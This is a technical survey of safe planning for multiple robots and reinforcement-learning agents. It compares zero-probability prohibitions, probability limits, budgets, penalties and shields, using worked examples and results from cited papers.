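The planner instead required each robot to succeed with probability at least 0.9 and both to succeed with probability at least 0.8. The first requirement implies the second, because if each robot fails with probability at most 0.1, the probability that at least one fails is at most 0.2, however their failures are related. The planner could therefore solve a separate problem for each robot. In each, it assumed that the other robot would keep to its own limit but otherwise do whatever was worst for their shared reward.

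Separate planning took 2.2 seconds, compared with 111 seconds for planning both robots together. On an eight-by-eight grid, it took 57 seconds instead of nine and a half hours and earned 98.6 per cent of the joint plan's reward. But each robot's mission concerned only its own goal and obstacle. A limit on the distance between the robots would be harder to divide between them, since neither robot can satisfy it by itself.

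### Learning from sampled runs

Expectations suit reinforcement learning because a learner can estimate them from sampled runs, and because a small change in the policy usually changes them only slightly. A learner can therefore measure its progress long before it meets the limit. Tests can also support a limit above zero without a model. If the probability of failure were 0.001, the chance of 3,000 independent runs without a failure would be only 5 per cent. However, no number of successful runs can establish that the probability is exactly zero.

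*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a probability limit to robots with continuous positions and speeds. With probability at least $p$, the agent should reach a goal without entering an unsafe state, and it should do so at the lowest possible cost. In states where this probability is attainable, the agent reduces its cost. In other states, it instead tries to raise its probability of success, so it still has an objective.

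The agent learns a value that gives a guaranteed lower bound on its probability of success. The bound is too low for long tasks, because a success after $T$ steps contributes only $\gamma^T$. The method corrects for this by dividing the bound by an estimate of the average $\gamma^T$ over successful runs. The result is useful for training, but it is no longer a guaranteed bound.

With $p = 0.5$ and 10 per cent noise in its actions, a simulated one-legged robot succeeded in 94 per cent of runs and a simulated running robot in 80 per cent. Two comparison methods with stricter constraints, including one that limited the average cost of the worst runs, became too cautious when every step had a cost and did badly. Methods that limited the plain expected cost did much better.

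Pan and colleagues also varied $p$ for the one-legged robot. At $p = 0$ it hardly moved, since that minimized cost. Between 0.1 and 0.7 it usually succeeded, at a moderate extra cost. From 0.8 upwards the cost rose sharply while the success rate barely improved. This is good evidence that the last few percentage points of reliability can add the most cost. But $p$ covers both reaching the goal and staying safe, so the experiment does not show how much of the added cost came from safety.

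### Limits for a whole fleet

With a large team, a designer may care more about the share of agents in an unsafe region than about any particular agent. *Policy Synthesis for Finite Populations of MDP Agents* (Fu and Dubey, 2026) describes the team by the fraction of agents in each state, so the size of the description does not depend on the number of agents. Its specification requires a given share of the agents to be in a target region at some time, with high probability. Until then, the share in the unsafe region must stay below a limit, also with high probability.

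Limiting the average share is not enough. A planner under such a limit will often keep the average exactly at the limit, because using the full allowance earns the most reward. The actual share varies around its average, so it then exceeds the limit about half the time. Adding agents makes the excesses smaller but no less frequent.

Fu and Dubey therefore estimate how much the share varies and keep the average some distance below the limit. They use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any random quantity $X$ with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$:

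$$\Pr(X \ge m + k s) \le \frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

To keep the probability of a violation below $\delta$, the average must be $k = \sqrt{(1-\delta)/\delta}$ standard deviations below the limit. For $\delta = 0.3$, this is about 1.5 standard deviations. The formula for the variation is approximate, so a strict guarantee also needs a bound on its error.

In their first experiment, up to 100 agents crossed a grid through three gaps in a wall. The probability that more than 30 per cent of them crowded into the same gap at once had to stay below 0.4. Across 500 simulated trials, a planner that limited only the average violated the crowding limit in 38 per cent of trials with 10 agents and 47 per cent with 100. With 20 or more agents, the new method violated it in 12 per cent of trials or fewer, and its reward was within 5 per cent of the other planner's.

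In the second experiment, electric cars shared a transformer. At most half of them could charge fast at once, and the probability of exceeding this capacity had to stay below 0.3 in each of 12 periods. The planner that limited only the average exceeded the capacity in about half of the trials in its worst period. For fleets of 50 or more, the new method reduced this to 8 per cent or less, but its reward was 4 to 8 per cent lower.

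These limits are useful for congestion, where one agent too many makes things only slightly worse. They do not prevent collisions, because a rule that lets 30 of 100 agents occupy one cell does not forbid two of them from touching.

The limits also apply to each period separately. If every period carried an independent 8 per cent risk of overload, 63 per cent of charging sessions would have at least one overload. To guarantee a limit of 0.3 for the whole session, the planner could divide it equally into 0.025 per period. Cantelli's inequality would then require a distance of 6.2 standard deviations. On a rough calculation that treats 100 cars as independent, the average share charging fast would have to fall from about 42 per cent to below 25 per cent.

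### Risk per decision and risk per run

Shields that permit some risk have the same gap between one step and the whole run. A common type blocks an action only if it would raise the probability of disaster by too much. Heck and colleagues show why this does not limit the total probability, using the earlier example of the three risky points, where a limit of 0.2 allows one avoidable risk but not two.

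At the first point, the shield calculates the probability of failure as if the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. Taking the first risk gives a total of 0.19, so the shield permits it. At the second point, the shield calculates only the probability of failure from there on. Taking the second risk also gives 0.19, so the shield permits that too. An agent that takes both risks exceeds the limit, because each calculation leaves out the other risk.

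The shield can avoid this mistake by tracking the risk already taken, but its decisions still depend on an assumption about how the agent would have behaved in the runs that did not happen. Heck and colleagues compare two extremes. An optimistic shield uses the assumption that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible in all of them. It never blocks an acceptable policy, but it may let an unacceptable one through. A pessimistic shield uses the assumption that the agent would have behaved as dangerously as possible. It guarantees that the risk stays within the limit, but in their experiments it blocked about as much as a shield that permits no risk.

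They also construct a shield from records of what an agent wants to do. They start by permitting only the safest actions, then go through the recorded choices one at a time, permitting a choice only if the most dangerous policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit for the whole run.

In a simulated drone delivery task, an agent trained only for reward crashed with probability 0.24. A shield with a limit of zero permitted 21 per cent of its choices. The constructed shield permitted 22 per cent with a limit of 0.01, 26 per cent with 0.05 and 66 per cent with 0.2. In this task, the agent gained many more choices only when the permitted risk was large. Results in other tasks were less regular, but they confirmed that a shield that judges each decision alone is unreliable. In a power-management task with a limit of 0.01, such a shield let the agent fail with probability 0.479, the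 same as with no shield.

The shield can also learn while the agent is working, as long as its permissions change only between runs. In the earlier example, a fair coin sends the agent into one of two rooms and the limit is 0.5. If the shield could update during a run, it would permit recklessness in whichever room the agent entered, because recklessness in that room alone leads to a total accident probability of 0.5. An agent that is reckless wherever it goes would then always have an accident, even though every version of the shield met the limit. Heck and colleagues therefore block a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, and permit it, if at all, from the next run onwards.

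## Can a penalty or a budget replace a prohibition?

A designer who wants no contact at all in the aisle could still use a budget of zero or a very high penalty. A budget of exactly zero is the same requirement as the zero-probability rule. A penalty has the advantage that ordinary learning methods can use it without a model of the aisle, while a shield needs one. In many models, a high enough penalty also leads to the same policies as the rule, but how high it must be depends on the smallest risk that any unsafe policy runs, which designers rarely know.

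### A budget of exactly zero

If every violation adds a positive cost to the run and nothing subtracts from the total, the expected cost is zero only if violations have probability zero. This is because a quantity that is never negative, and is positive with nonzero probability, has a positive average. The same holds with discounting. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies deterministic systems with a cost of $\gamma^T$ for a failure at step $T$, and this cost is zero only for a system that never fails.

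The equivalence fails if costs can be negative. If each wait earned a credit of 0.001, robots that waited once for every pass would have an expected cost of zero and would still sometimes touch. Rounding can also make it fail. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a failure after 1,400 steps adds less than one millionth to the discounted cost, so a solver that treats such small amounts as zero would accept it.

A budget above zero always allows some risk if the model contains a risky policy. Suppose that policy has an expected cost of $c$ and the budget is a smaller number $d$. The agents can toss a biased coin before the run, following the risky policy with probability $d/c$ and a safe one otherwise, which makes their expected cost exactly $d$. In the aisle, a budget of 0.01 expected contacts allows ten passes at 0.001 each, and a budget of 0.001 still allows one.

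A zero budget also means that the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ can rise but never fall, because the measured cost can't go below zero. Once $\lambda$ is high enough, the robots stop oscillating between passing and waiting and always wait. But $\lambda$ rises only after a contact, and with a contact probability of 0.001 per pass, a batch of 100 passes contains no contact about nine times in ten.

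### How large a penalty must be

If a pass earns 1, a wait earns nothing and a pass leads to contact with probability 0.001, the robots stop passing once the penalty for contact exceeds 1,000, the value around which the Lagrange multiplier oscillated. If contact happens only once in a million passes, the penalty must exceed 1,000,000. A designer therefore needs a larger penalty to rule out a rarer accident.

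At the threshold itself, passing, waiting and every mixture of the two are equally good. Massiani and colleagues conclude that a penalty alone is badly suited to a budget above zero. With the earlier budget of 0.00025 scrapes per meeting, the best policy was to pass a quarter of the time, and no penalty makes that policy better than all the others. A penalty is a better substitute for a prohibition, or zero budget, because every penalty above the threshold leads to the same choice.

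The same argument works for any finite model in which one planner sees the whole joint state and chooses all the actions. Suppose the rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ per step, the planner discounts by $\gamma$, and at least one policy is safe. The planner subtracts a penalty $P$ at the step $T$ when a run first enters AVOID. A policy's discounted violation probability is the average of $\gamma^T$ over all runs, counting runs that never enter AVOID as zero.

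A safe policy never pays the penalty, so its total is at least 0. An unsafe policy earns at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and pays on average $P$ times its discounted violation probability. There are only finitely many deterministic policies that look only at the current state, so among the unsafe ones there is a smallest discounted violation probability, $\delta$, and it is above zero. If

$$P > \frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta},$$

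every unsafe deterministic policy has a negative total and is worse than the safe one. Models of this kind always have an optimal policy that is deterministic, so that policy must be safe. It also earns the highest reward of all the safe policies, because the penalty takes nothing away from them.

If the robots in the aisle meet at every step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the policy of always passing has a discounted violation probability of about 0.091. The bound is then about 1,100, slightly above the true threshold of 1,000.

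The argument needs $\delta$ to be positive, and this can fail when there are infinitely many actions. For example, suppose a robot can choose any speed $v$ from 0 to 1, earns $v$ and crashes with probability $v^2$. If a crash carries a penalty $P \ge 1$, the robot's expected payoff $v - Pv^2$ is largest at $v = 1/(2P)$, so raising the penalty slows the robot down but never stops it. The argument also fails for agents that randomise separately, as in the guarded-door game, where no finite penalty makes hiding the best policy.

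### Violations far in the future

Discounting reduces the weight of penalties for late violations, so the penalty has to be large enough to make up for the delay. Massiani and colleagues give a formula for such a penalty in deterministic systems, including some with continuous positions and speeds. In these systems, failure can become unavoidable well before it happens, as when the car can no longer brake before the cliff. If failure always happens within $T$ steps of becoming unavoidable, the formula gives a one-off penalty that is certain to be large enough.

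*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses a different scheme, which subtracts an amount $C$ at every step after the failure, forever. For rewards between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, the condition is

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{T}} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the two schemes come to nearly the same total:

| Longest delay before failure | One-off penalty | Charge per step | Discounted total of the charges |
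|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 13 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 steps | 177 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 steps | 15,300 | 151 | 15,100 |

In both schemes a doomed system is certain to fail. If it failed only one time in a thousand, the penalty would have to be roughly a thousand times larger again.

A designer can reduce the effect of the delay by moving $\gamma$ closer to one, which makes the planner look further ahead. But Junges and colleagues point out that this drastically limits the size of the problems that reward-based methods can solve when agents only partially observe the state.

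### What a learner sees of a small risk

To calculate $\delta$, a designer has to know which policies are unsafe and how often the least dangerous of them reaches a forbidden state. The deletion algorithm needs only the list of possible transitions. So a designer who knows enough to set the penalty correctly also knows enough to forbid the unsafe actions.

Without this knowledge, the designer can still guess a very large penalty. In theory this does no harm, since raising the penalty further above the threshold doesn't change the best policy. But a learner has to discover the risk from samples. Suppose the risk of contact is one in a million per pass and the penalty is two million. A pass is then worth $1 - 2 = -1$ on average, so the robots should wait. Yet there is a 90 per cent chance that the learner sees no contact in its first 100,000 passes, in which case every pass has earned 1.

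The standard deviation of a single pass is about $2{,}000{,}000 \times \sqrt{10^{-6}} = 2{,}000$. The average over $n$ passes is off by about $2{,}000/\sqrt{n}$, so the learner needs about four million passes before this error is as small as the value it is estimating. A higher penalty hardly helps, because it increases the error along with the value. Even with an enormous penalty, the learner needs about a million passes, which is the average number it takes to see one contact.

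*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) reports this effect in a simulated pursuit, where an agent had to reach a door before a faster robot caught it. The shield blocked even moves with a very low probability of collision. Agents without the shield made those moves, rarely collided and earned about the same average reward as agents with it.

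When a contact does occur, a huge penalty can disrupt learning. Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties may lead to poor exploration and numerical problems. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best, but the designer doesn't know how large that is.

### When the agents run forever

Over an unlimited time, the winning region $W$ from the deletion algorithm determines the best possible probability of staying safe. Agents inside $W$ can stay safe with probability one. Outside it, as the estimate for limit-sure avoidance showed, agents in a finite model fail within the next $|S|$ steps with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon > 0$, whatever they do. Agents that stay outside $W$ for $k$ periods of this length survive with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, which shrinks to zero. Almost every run thus enters either AVOID or $W$, and

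$$\max_\sigma \Pr\nolimits^\sigma(\text{never reach AVOID}) = \max_\sigma \Pr\nolimits^\sigma(\text{reach } W \text{ before AVOID}).$$

If $W$ is empty, every policy eventually fails with probability one.

This also restricts what agents can do under a probability limit above zero. Every action that the zero-probability shield would block has at least some fixed positive probability of leading to failure, so agents that take infinitely many such actions almost surely fail. With a limit of 0.01 on the probability of ever touching, the robots can pass ten times, but must then wait at every later meeting, as they would under the prohibition.

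With a penalty of 1,001, the robots never pass, but with a penalty of 999, just below the threshold, they pass at every meeting and almost surely touch eventually. Over unlimited time, a small error in the penalty can therefore change the probability of contact from zero to one.

### When no policy is safe

If every policy breaks the zero-probability rule, a planner can't use the rule to choose between them. Suppose the robots can't wait and must pass either slowly, with a contact probability of 0.001, or fast, with 0.01. Neither policy satisfies the rule, although passing fast is ten times as likely to cause contact.

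Defenders of the rule can reply that the planner should minimise risk first and consider reward only among policies that tie for the lowest risk. When a safe policy exists, this gives the same result as the zero-probability rule. Pan and colleagues use a similar order of priorities for limits above zero.

Over unlimited time, though, this reply doesn't help in the aisle example without waiting. The winning region is empty, so both speeds lead to contact with probability one and tie for the lowest risk. The planner has to fix a horizon to distinguish them. Over 100 passes, the probability of contact is 9.5 per cent at the slow speed and 63 per cent at the fast one, so the slow speed is better.

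The deletion algorithm can also be stopped after $k$ rounds. The remaining set $W_k$ then contains exactly the states from which the agents can be sure of avoiding AVOID for $k$ more steps. A planner that uses this set guarantees zero probability of reaching AVOID during those steps, but the agents may be unable to avoid it afterward. For example, a car that only has to be safe for the next two seconds can keep to that rule until it is too close to the cliff to brake.

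Minimising risk first can also sacrifice a lot of reward. It means choosing a policy with a risk of 0.0950 over one with a risk of 0.0951, however much more reward the second one earns. A designer who finds this unreasonable has to decide how much reward is worth how much risk, which again means choosing a penalty or a budget.

### The highest reward without any risk

Where safe policies do exist, planners often combine the prohibition with an ordinary reward:

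$$\max_\sigma\ \mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\nolimits^\sigma(\text{AVOID}) = 0.$$

With full observation, the constraint disappears as soon as the shield has removed the forbidden actions. For each state $s$ in $W$, the planner solves

$$V(s) = \max_{a \,\in\, \text{allowed}(s)} \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big],$$

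where $V(s)$ is the highest expected reward that the agents can still earn from $s$. This is the usual equation for a Markov decision process without constraints, only with fewer actions to choose from. The designer doesn't have to put a number on a collision, and no reward is large enough to buy one.

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set the same task for teams, which must maximize team reward over the joint policies that are safe on every run. They note that a deterministic joint policy can achieve this maximum.

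The combination is especially useful when agents don't know the rewards in advance. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (2015), Junges, Jansen and colleagues consider a robot that must avoid a wandering janitor and can learn how much energy each floor surface takes to cross only by driving over it. They first compute a set of safe policies and then let the robot learn which of them uses the least energy.

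This method allows the limit on the probability of failure to be above zero, so choices that are acceptable separately can exceed the limit together, as at the three risky points. The number of such conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of states, so the method computes only part of the safe set, learns the best policy in it, excludes that policy and starts again. With a limit of zero there are no such conflicts, and the robot can learn within the whole safe set from the start.

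If the agents must also reach a goal, a best policy may not exist. Suppose they earn 1 per step until they arrive and nothing afterwards. For every policy that arrives with probability one, there is then another that also does so but arrives a step later and earns more. A designer can prevent this by placing enough of the reward at the goal. Carr and colleagues work on this combined task and also require every policy the agent uses during training, not only the final one, to satisfy the specification.

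The penalty calculation also shows how much delay the prohibition can cause. If a pass saves one minute and leads to contact once in a million times, robots forbidden to pass wait a million minutes, or nearly two years, for each contact they prevent. That delay is absurd for a scrape but may be reasonable for a collision that could kill someone.

### Penalties and shields in experiments

In an early comparison, *It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020), one controller was trained to drive all the cars following a leader, in lines of two to ten cars. At each time unit, every car could brake, hold its speed or accelerate, and the leader chose at random. The controller earned between 0 and 1 per step for keeping the gaps small, but received −1 if any gap fell to 5 metres or reached 200 metres.

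Bloem and colleagues ran each controller without a shield and with a post-posed shield that replaced unsafe accelerations. They trained a second set of controllers with the shield in place. Each run lasted 2,000 time units or until a crash, and the shielded cars never crashed.

| Cars | Crashes without shield | Reward without shield | Reward with shield added after training | Reward with shield in training too |
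|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 703 | 747 | 915 | 603 |
| 4 | 13 | 1,070 | 685 | 393 |
| 6 | 0 | 638 | 617 | 375 |
| 8 | 85 | 477 | 495 | 386 |
| 10 | 983 | 170 | 608 | 342 |

The crash counts are out of 1,000 runs. The caption of the original results gives 10,000, but the average running times fit only 1,000.

Where crashes were common, the shield raised the reward, because a crash ended the run early. With four cars, it lowered the reward by 36 per cent and prevented crashes in 1.3 per cent of runs. Bloem and colleagues explain that the unshielded controllers exploited a low risk. The leader had to brake ten times in a row to stop from its top speed of 20 metres per second, which has a probability of 1 in 59,049 from any given moment. The shield still kept enough distance for that case.

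The six-car controller ran without a shield and never crashed, but this doesn't show that it was safe. A controller that crashes on average once in 500 runs would produce the same record 13.5 per cent of the time.

The experiment is a weak test of penalties because it used only one, −1, which is no larger than the reward a single step of good driving can earn. Training with the shield led to a lower reward in all five lines than adding it after training, whereas Alshiekh and colleagues had found that shielded agents tended to learn faster. Bloem and colleagues say that more experiments are needed to understand this.

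Carr and colleagues tested larger penalties on six partially observable tasks. In three of them, the penalty for failure was 1,000 points, equal to the reward for success. Averaged over all six tasks, an agent without a shield failed in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes and 1,023 times after training, while the shielded agent never failed. Some of the unshielded agents never learned the task properly, so these failures don't show that the penalty was too small.

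They also tried using the shield to train the agent and then removing it. When they switched it off suddenly after 1,000 episodes, the agent failed 1,867 times during training and 502 times afterwards. When they phased it out gradually, those numbers fell to 27 and 5. The agent had learned most of what the shield enforced, but without the shield it was no longer guaranteed to avoid failure.

In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, an agent crossing a slippery path received 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for sliding into lava. Without a shield, it learned to earn a reasonable reward but still fell in throughout training. In a grid with a pursuer, where being caught also gave −1, the unshielded agent never learned to escape, while the shielded agent soon reached the goal and avoided the pursuer. The penalty may have been too small for the lava, where a faster route can be worth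 a rare fall. That doesn't explain the pursuer result, because the unshielded agent's reward stayed low there too.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by tuning the alternatives first. It tries six penalties from 0.1 to 1 and keeps the one with the fewest violations. It also tunes a Lagrange multiplier, whose results depend heavily on the step size. At one cost limit on the larger map, the average return was 0.607 with a step size of 0.01, 0.203 with 0.05 and zero with 0.15.

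Learners can also satisfy a limit and still do the task badly. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which permits a small probability of failure, two standard constrained learners appeared to learn the limit correctly, but neither found the best reward in every task. The shielded learner stayed within the limit during and after training. It learned somewhat more slowly than an unconstrained learner, and much more slowly in two tasks where the direct route was too dangerous and it had to find another.

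## Keeping within a distance of another agent at all times

The deletion algorithm can solve the example of the leader and the follower on a line. The planner controls only the follower, and the leader may step back, stand still or step forward at any time. The distance rule concerns both agents, but only the follower has to obey it.

### The follower's allowed moves

As before, the leader's move $u$ and the follower's move $v$ change the gap from $z$ to $z + u - v$. The follower has to choose $v$ before it knows $u$, so a move is safe only if the new gap stays within $D$ for all three values of $u$. The leader can add at most one to the size of $z - v$, which gives the condition

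$$|z - v| \le D - 1.$$

For $D = 2$, the follower has these moves:

| Gap $z$ | Allowed moves | Number |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1, 0 | 2 |
| 0 | −1, 0, +1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0, +1 | 2 |
| 2 | +1 | 1 |

Every permitted gap has at least one allowed move, so the deletion algorithm removes no gaps and the follower can stay safe forever. For any $D \ge 1$, the follower stays safe if it steps towards the leader whenever the gap isn't zero and stands still otherwise. The follower needs to know the gap to use the table, so it can't use the table if it loses sight of the leader.

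With $D = 1$, the follower has only one allowed move at each gap, $v = z$. This move takes it to where the leader was at the start of the step, so after the first step the follower repeats each of the leader's moves one step late. With $D = 0$, the condition becomes $|z - v| \le -1$, which no move satisfies.

A larger $D$ gives the follower more freedom. For every $D \ge 1$, the shield blocks exactly six combinations of gap and move, out of 9 for $D = 1$, 15 for $D = 2$ and 63 for $D = 10$.

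However, the leader can take this freedom away by walking forward without stopping. If the follower doesn't keep up, the gap soon reaches $D$. The follower's only allowed move is then forward, and it has to keep walking for as long as the leader does. So no policy guarantees that the follower will return to a charger more than $D$ steps away.

### Knowing more about the leader

If the follower sees the leader's move before choosing its own, it can copy the move, and even $D = 0$ is possible. In general, seeing the move first reduces the distance the follower can guarantee by exactly one. The follower then knows the gap $w = z + u$ and needs $|w - v| \le D$, which is the earlier condition with $D + 1$ in place of $D$.

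Knowing how the leader moves helps the follower if it rules out a move. For example, the earlier leader steps forward with probability 0.7, stands still with probability 0.3 and never steps back, so the follower now needs $-D \le z - v \le D - 1$. For $D = 2$, this gives the follower one more move at each of $z = -1$ and $z = -2$, where it is ahead of the leader, but no extra moves when it is behind.

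A planner that maximises expected value also takes the sizes of the probabilities into account. Suppose the gap is 2, which is also the limit, and the leader steps away with probability 0.01 and otherwise stands still. The follower earns 1 if it stands still to take a measurement and nothing if it steps forward, and breaking the rule costs 50. Standing still is then worth

$$1 - 0.01 \times 50 = 0.5,$$

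so the planner chooses it. The zero-probability rule forbids it and allows only the step forward.

The risk builds up if the follower stays at the limit. That may be acceptable if losing the leader only drops a radio link for a moment, but much less so if the follower carries the leader's oxygen.

### A faster leader

On an endless line, a leader that can move up to two positions per step can escape every follower of speed one, however large $D$ is. The follower now needs $|z - v| \le D - 2$. At a gap of $D$, even a step towards the leader gives only $D - 1$, so the algorithm deletes the gaps $D$ and $-D$ in the first round. The largest remaining gap is then $D - 1$, which it deletes in the second round for the same reason, and after $D$ rounds no gaps are left.

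For $D = 10$ and a gap of zero, eleven consecutive double steps forward by the leader break the rule whatever the follower does. If the leader chooses each of its five moves with equal probability, the probability of this run is about one in 49 million. The winning region is still empty, so over unlimited time the follower almost surely fails.

Walls can make it possible for a follower to stay within the required distance. *Spy game* (Costa, Martins and Sampaio, 2021) studies a game in which a spy moves first and guards of speed one respond. After each response, at least one guard must be within distance $d$ of the spy. On any map, one guard is enough against a spy of speed one, because it can start at the spy's position and copy every move.

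Costa and colleagues cite an exact formula from earlier work for a faster spy in a corridor. At speed two, one guard is enough if and only if the corridor has at most $4d + 2$ cells. The limit comes from how far the spy must run to escape. Suppose the spy starts in cell 1. The guard must be within distance $d$, so it starts no further along than cell $d + 1$. After $t$ double steps, the spy is in cell $2t + 1$ and the guard has reached cell $d + t + 1$ at best, so they are at least $t - d$ cells apart. This distance first exceeds $d$ when $t = 2d + 1$, and the spy needs a corridor of $4d + 3$ cells to run that far. With $d = 10$, one guard can therefore keep up in a corridor of 42 cells but not in one of 43.

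More guards also help, but open ground may require a great many. Cohen, Hilaire and colleagues (2016), in *Spy-Game on Graphs*, prove that the number of guards needed on an $n \times n$ grid grows faster than $n$. Finding this number is NP-hard for every spy speed of two or more, so no known method is fast on every map, and most researchers doubt that one exists. For a fixed number $k$ of guards and a map with $n$ places, Costa and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time grows at most like $n^{3k+2}$, so each additional guard multiplies the bound by $n^3$.

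### An unreliable follower

The follower also loses its guarantee if its moves sometimes fail. Suppose each move fails with probability 0.01, leaving the follower where it was, and the leader again has speed one. At a gap of $D$, the leader may step away just as the follower's move fails, so the algorithm deletes this gap. It then deletes the smaller gaps in turn, and the winning region is empty after $D + 1$ rounds.

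For $D = 2$, one way to break the rule from $z = 0$ takes three steps. The follower stands still while the leader steps forward, and then the leader steps forward twice more while both of the follower's moves fail. If the leader's three moves are equally likely, the probability of this sequence is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3 \times 0.01^2 \approx 3.7 \times 10^{-6},$$

or 3.7 in a million.

The risk recurs at every step, though. With $D = 2$, a follower that always tries to step towards the leader loses it after about 90,000 steps on average, or 25 hours at one step per second. Each additional unit of distance multiplies the average by about 200, to seven months for $D = 3$ and more than a century for $D = 4$. None of the three designs satisfies the zero-probability rule.

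### Which agent has to yield

In both cases, a small restriction on the leader restores the guarantee. With the unreliable follower, it is enough that the leader never steps away when the gap is already $D$. If the follower's move then fails, the gap stays the same or shrinks. With the fast leader and $D \ge 2$, it is enough that the leader never takes a double step away at a gap of $D$. The rule sets the same limit on the gap in every version but doesn't specify which agent has to yield.

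In *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2019) give each agent a program that compares its planned path with the paths of the agents it can communicate with, a fixed number of steps ahead. If the plans would break the safety rule, the agents' current priorities determine whose path changes. In one example, a blue and a green agent would enter the same cell after two steps, so the blue agent replaces its three-step path with a five-step detour and the green agent keeps its path.

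The priorities change over time so that every agent has the highest priority at some point and none has to give way forever. In collision tests with 50 agents on a 50-by-50 grid, finding a new path took a few seconds per agent. Computing one central shield in advance was impractical for more than four agents on a five-by-five grid. Raju and colleagues also prove that if the agents can stand idle and a further condition holds, their method finds safe behaviour whenever it exists.

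### Keeping apart

If every agent stops, the distances between them stay the same, so stopping together is safe under any rule about distance. If only one agent stops, the effect depends on the rule. Robots in a warehouse can go around one that has stopped, since it occupies only one place. But a follower that stops confines its leader to the $2D + 1$ positions around it, and the leader breaks the rule if it has to go elsewhere. Staying together can therefore require constant movement. Garg and colleagues note that a team may have to hold a formation just to stay connected.

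An agent that must keep its distance from others can safely fall back on standing still only if they avoid it. Suppose the follower must keep at least $m \ge 1$ positions away from a leader that may do anything. On an endless line, a follower at distance $m$ can always keep the gap from shrinking by stepping away from the leader. In a corridor with walls at both ends, the leader can trap the follower against a wall, so the winning region is empty. Walls help a follower that must stay close, because they limit where the leader can run.

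Sometimes both rules apply, as they do for cars in a platoon. If the follower must stay behind the leader with a gap between $m$ and $D$, it needs

$$m + 1 \le z - v \le D - 1.$$

This is possible only if $D \ge m + 2$, which leaves at least three permitted gaps. With exactly three gaps, the follower has one allowed move at each gap, as it did when it only had to stay within distance 1.

### Staying connected in a larger team

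With more than two agents, keeping apart still requires a separate rule for each pair, while staying connected is a single rule about the whole team. In a chain of ten robots with radio range $R$, the robots at the ends may be up to $9R$ apart, and the pairs that link the chain may change over time.

Garg and colleagues express this requirement with the Laplacian matrix of the network. Its diagonal lists the number of links that each robot has, and it has a $-1$ for every linked pair. The network is connected exactly when the second-smallest eigenvalue is above zero. For three robots in a row, with links between neighbours only, the matrix is

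$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3. If the third robot drifts out of range, they become 0, 0 and 2, so the second-smallest is zero.

Conflict-based search, a common method for multi-agent path planning, first plans a path for each agent separately. When two paths collide, it forbids one of the two agents from being at that place at that time. A broken connection can't always be traced to one pair of agents, so *Conflict-Based Search for Connected Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2020) adds positive constraints, which require a particular agent to be at a particular place at a given time, usually where it can communicate with another agent.

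### Finding a route that keeps agents apart

In multi-agent path finding, one planner moves all the agents on a map, and every move succeeds. Standing still would keep the agents within the required distance, so the hard part is moving them to their targets without breaking that rule on the way.

*Distance-Constrained Unlabeled Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Suzuki, Tamura and Okumura, 2026) studies identical agents, any of which may fill any target. Every two agents must always stay more than $r$ moves apart. If $r = 0$, they only have to avoid sharing a place, and a fast algorithm finds the shortest plan. For $r = 1$, even deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which Suzuki and colleagues credit to Křišťan and Svoboda. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that can be solved with memory that grows moderately with the input, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for any of them. Suzuki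 and colleagues add that some solvable cases of the pathfinding problem have only extremely long solutions.

Zhang, Kamiyama and Yoshiwatari (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of Multi-Agent Path Finding for Large Agents*, prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete for disc-shaped agents that move one at a time. It remains PSPACE-complete even if the agents move only horizontally and vertically on a flat map whose paths don't cross.

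Their proof shows how an agent's size makes planning difficult. An agent that needs space around it blocks places it never enters, so it can be impossible for agents to occupy two places at once even when those places are on separate paths. Zhang and colleagues link such places with corridors that each have one more place than agents. When the agents in a corridor shift along one by one, the free place moves to the other end and unblocks a junction there. Enough of these corridors can reproduce a sliding-token puzzle that earlier researchers had proved PSPACE-complete.

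Many maps are far easier than this worst case. Suzuki and colleagues developed a search method that chooses the agents' next positions one after another. An agent with no valid move stays where it is, and they prove that the agents still meet every distance requirement. Because staying in place can leave the team stuck, the method also tries other moves and swaps the agents' targets.

In one test, 30 agents with $r = 1$ moved across a 64-by-64 grid with random obstacles. An exact method solved 84 per cent of the problems within the one-minute limit, averaging 40 seconds on those. The search method solved all of them in about 0.2 seconds each, although its plans were about 60 per cent longer than the shortest ones. On larger problems, it could handle hundreds of agents.

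### Finding a route that keeps agents together

For identical agents, staying connected can be much easier than keeping apart. In *Polynomial-time Configuration Generator for Connected Unlabeled Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Suzuki and Okumura (2025) require the agents to occupy a connected group of neighbouring places at every step. If the starting and target groups are both connected, a plan always exists, and for $n$ agents it needs at most $n - 1$ steps more than the greatest distance between any two places on the map.

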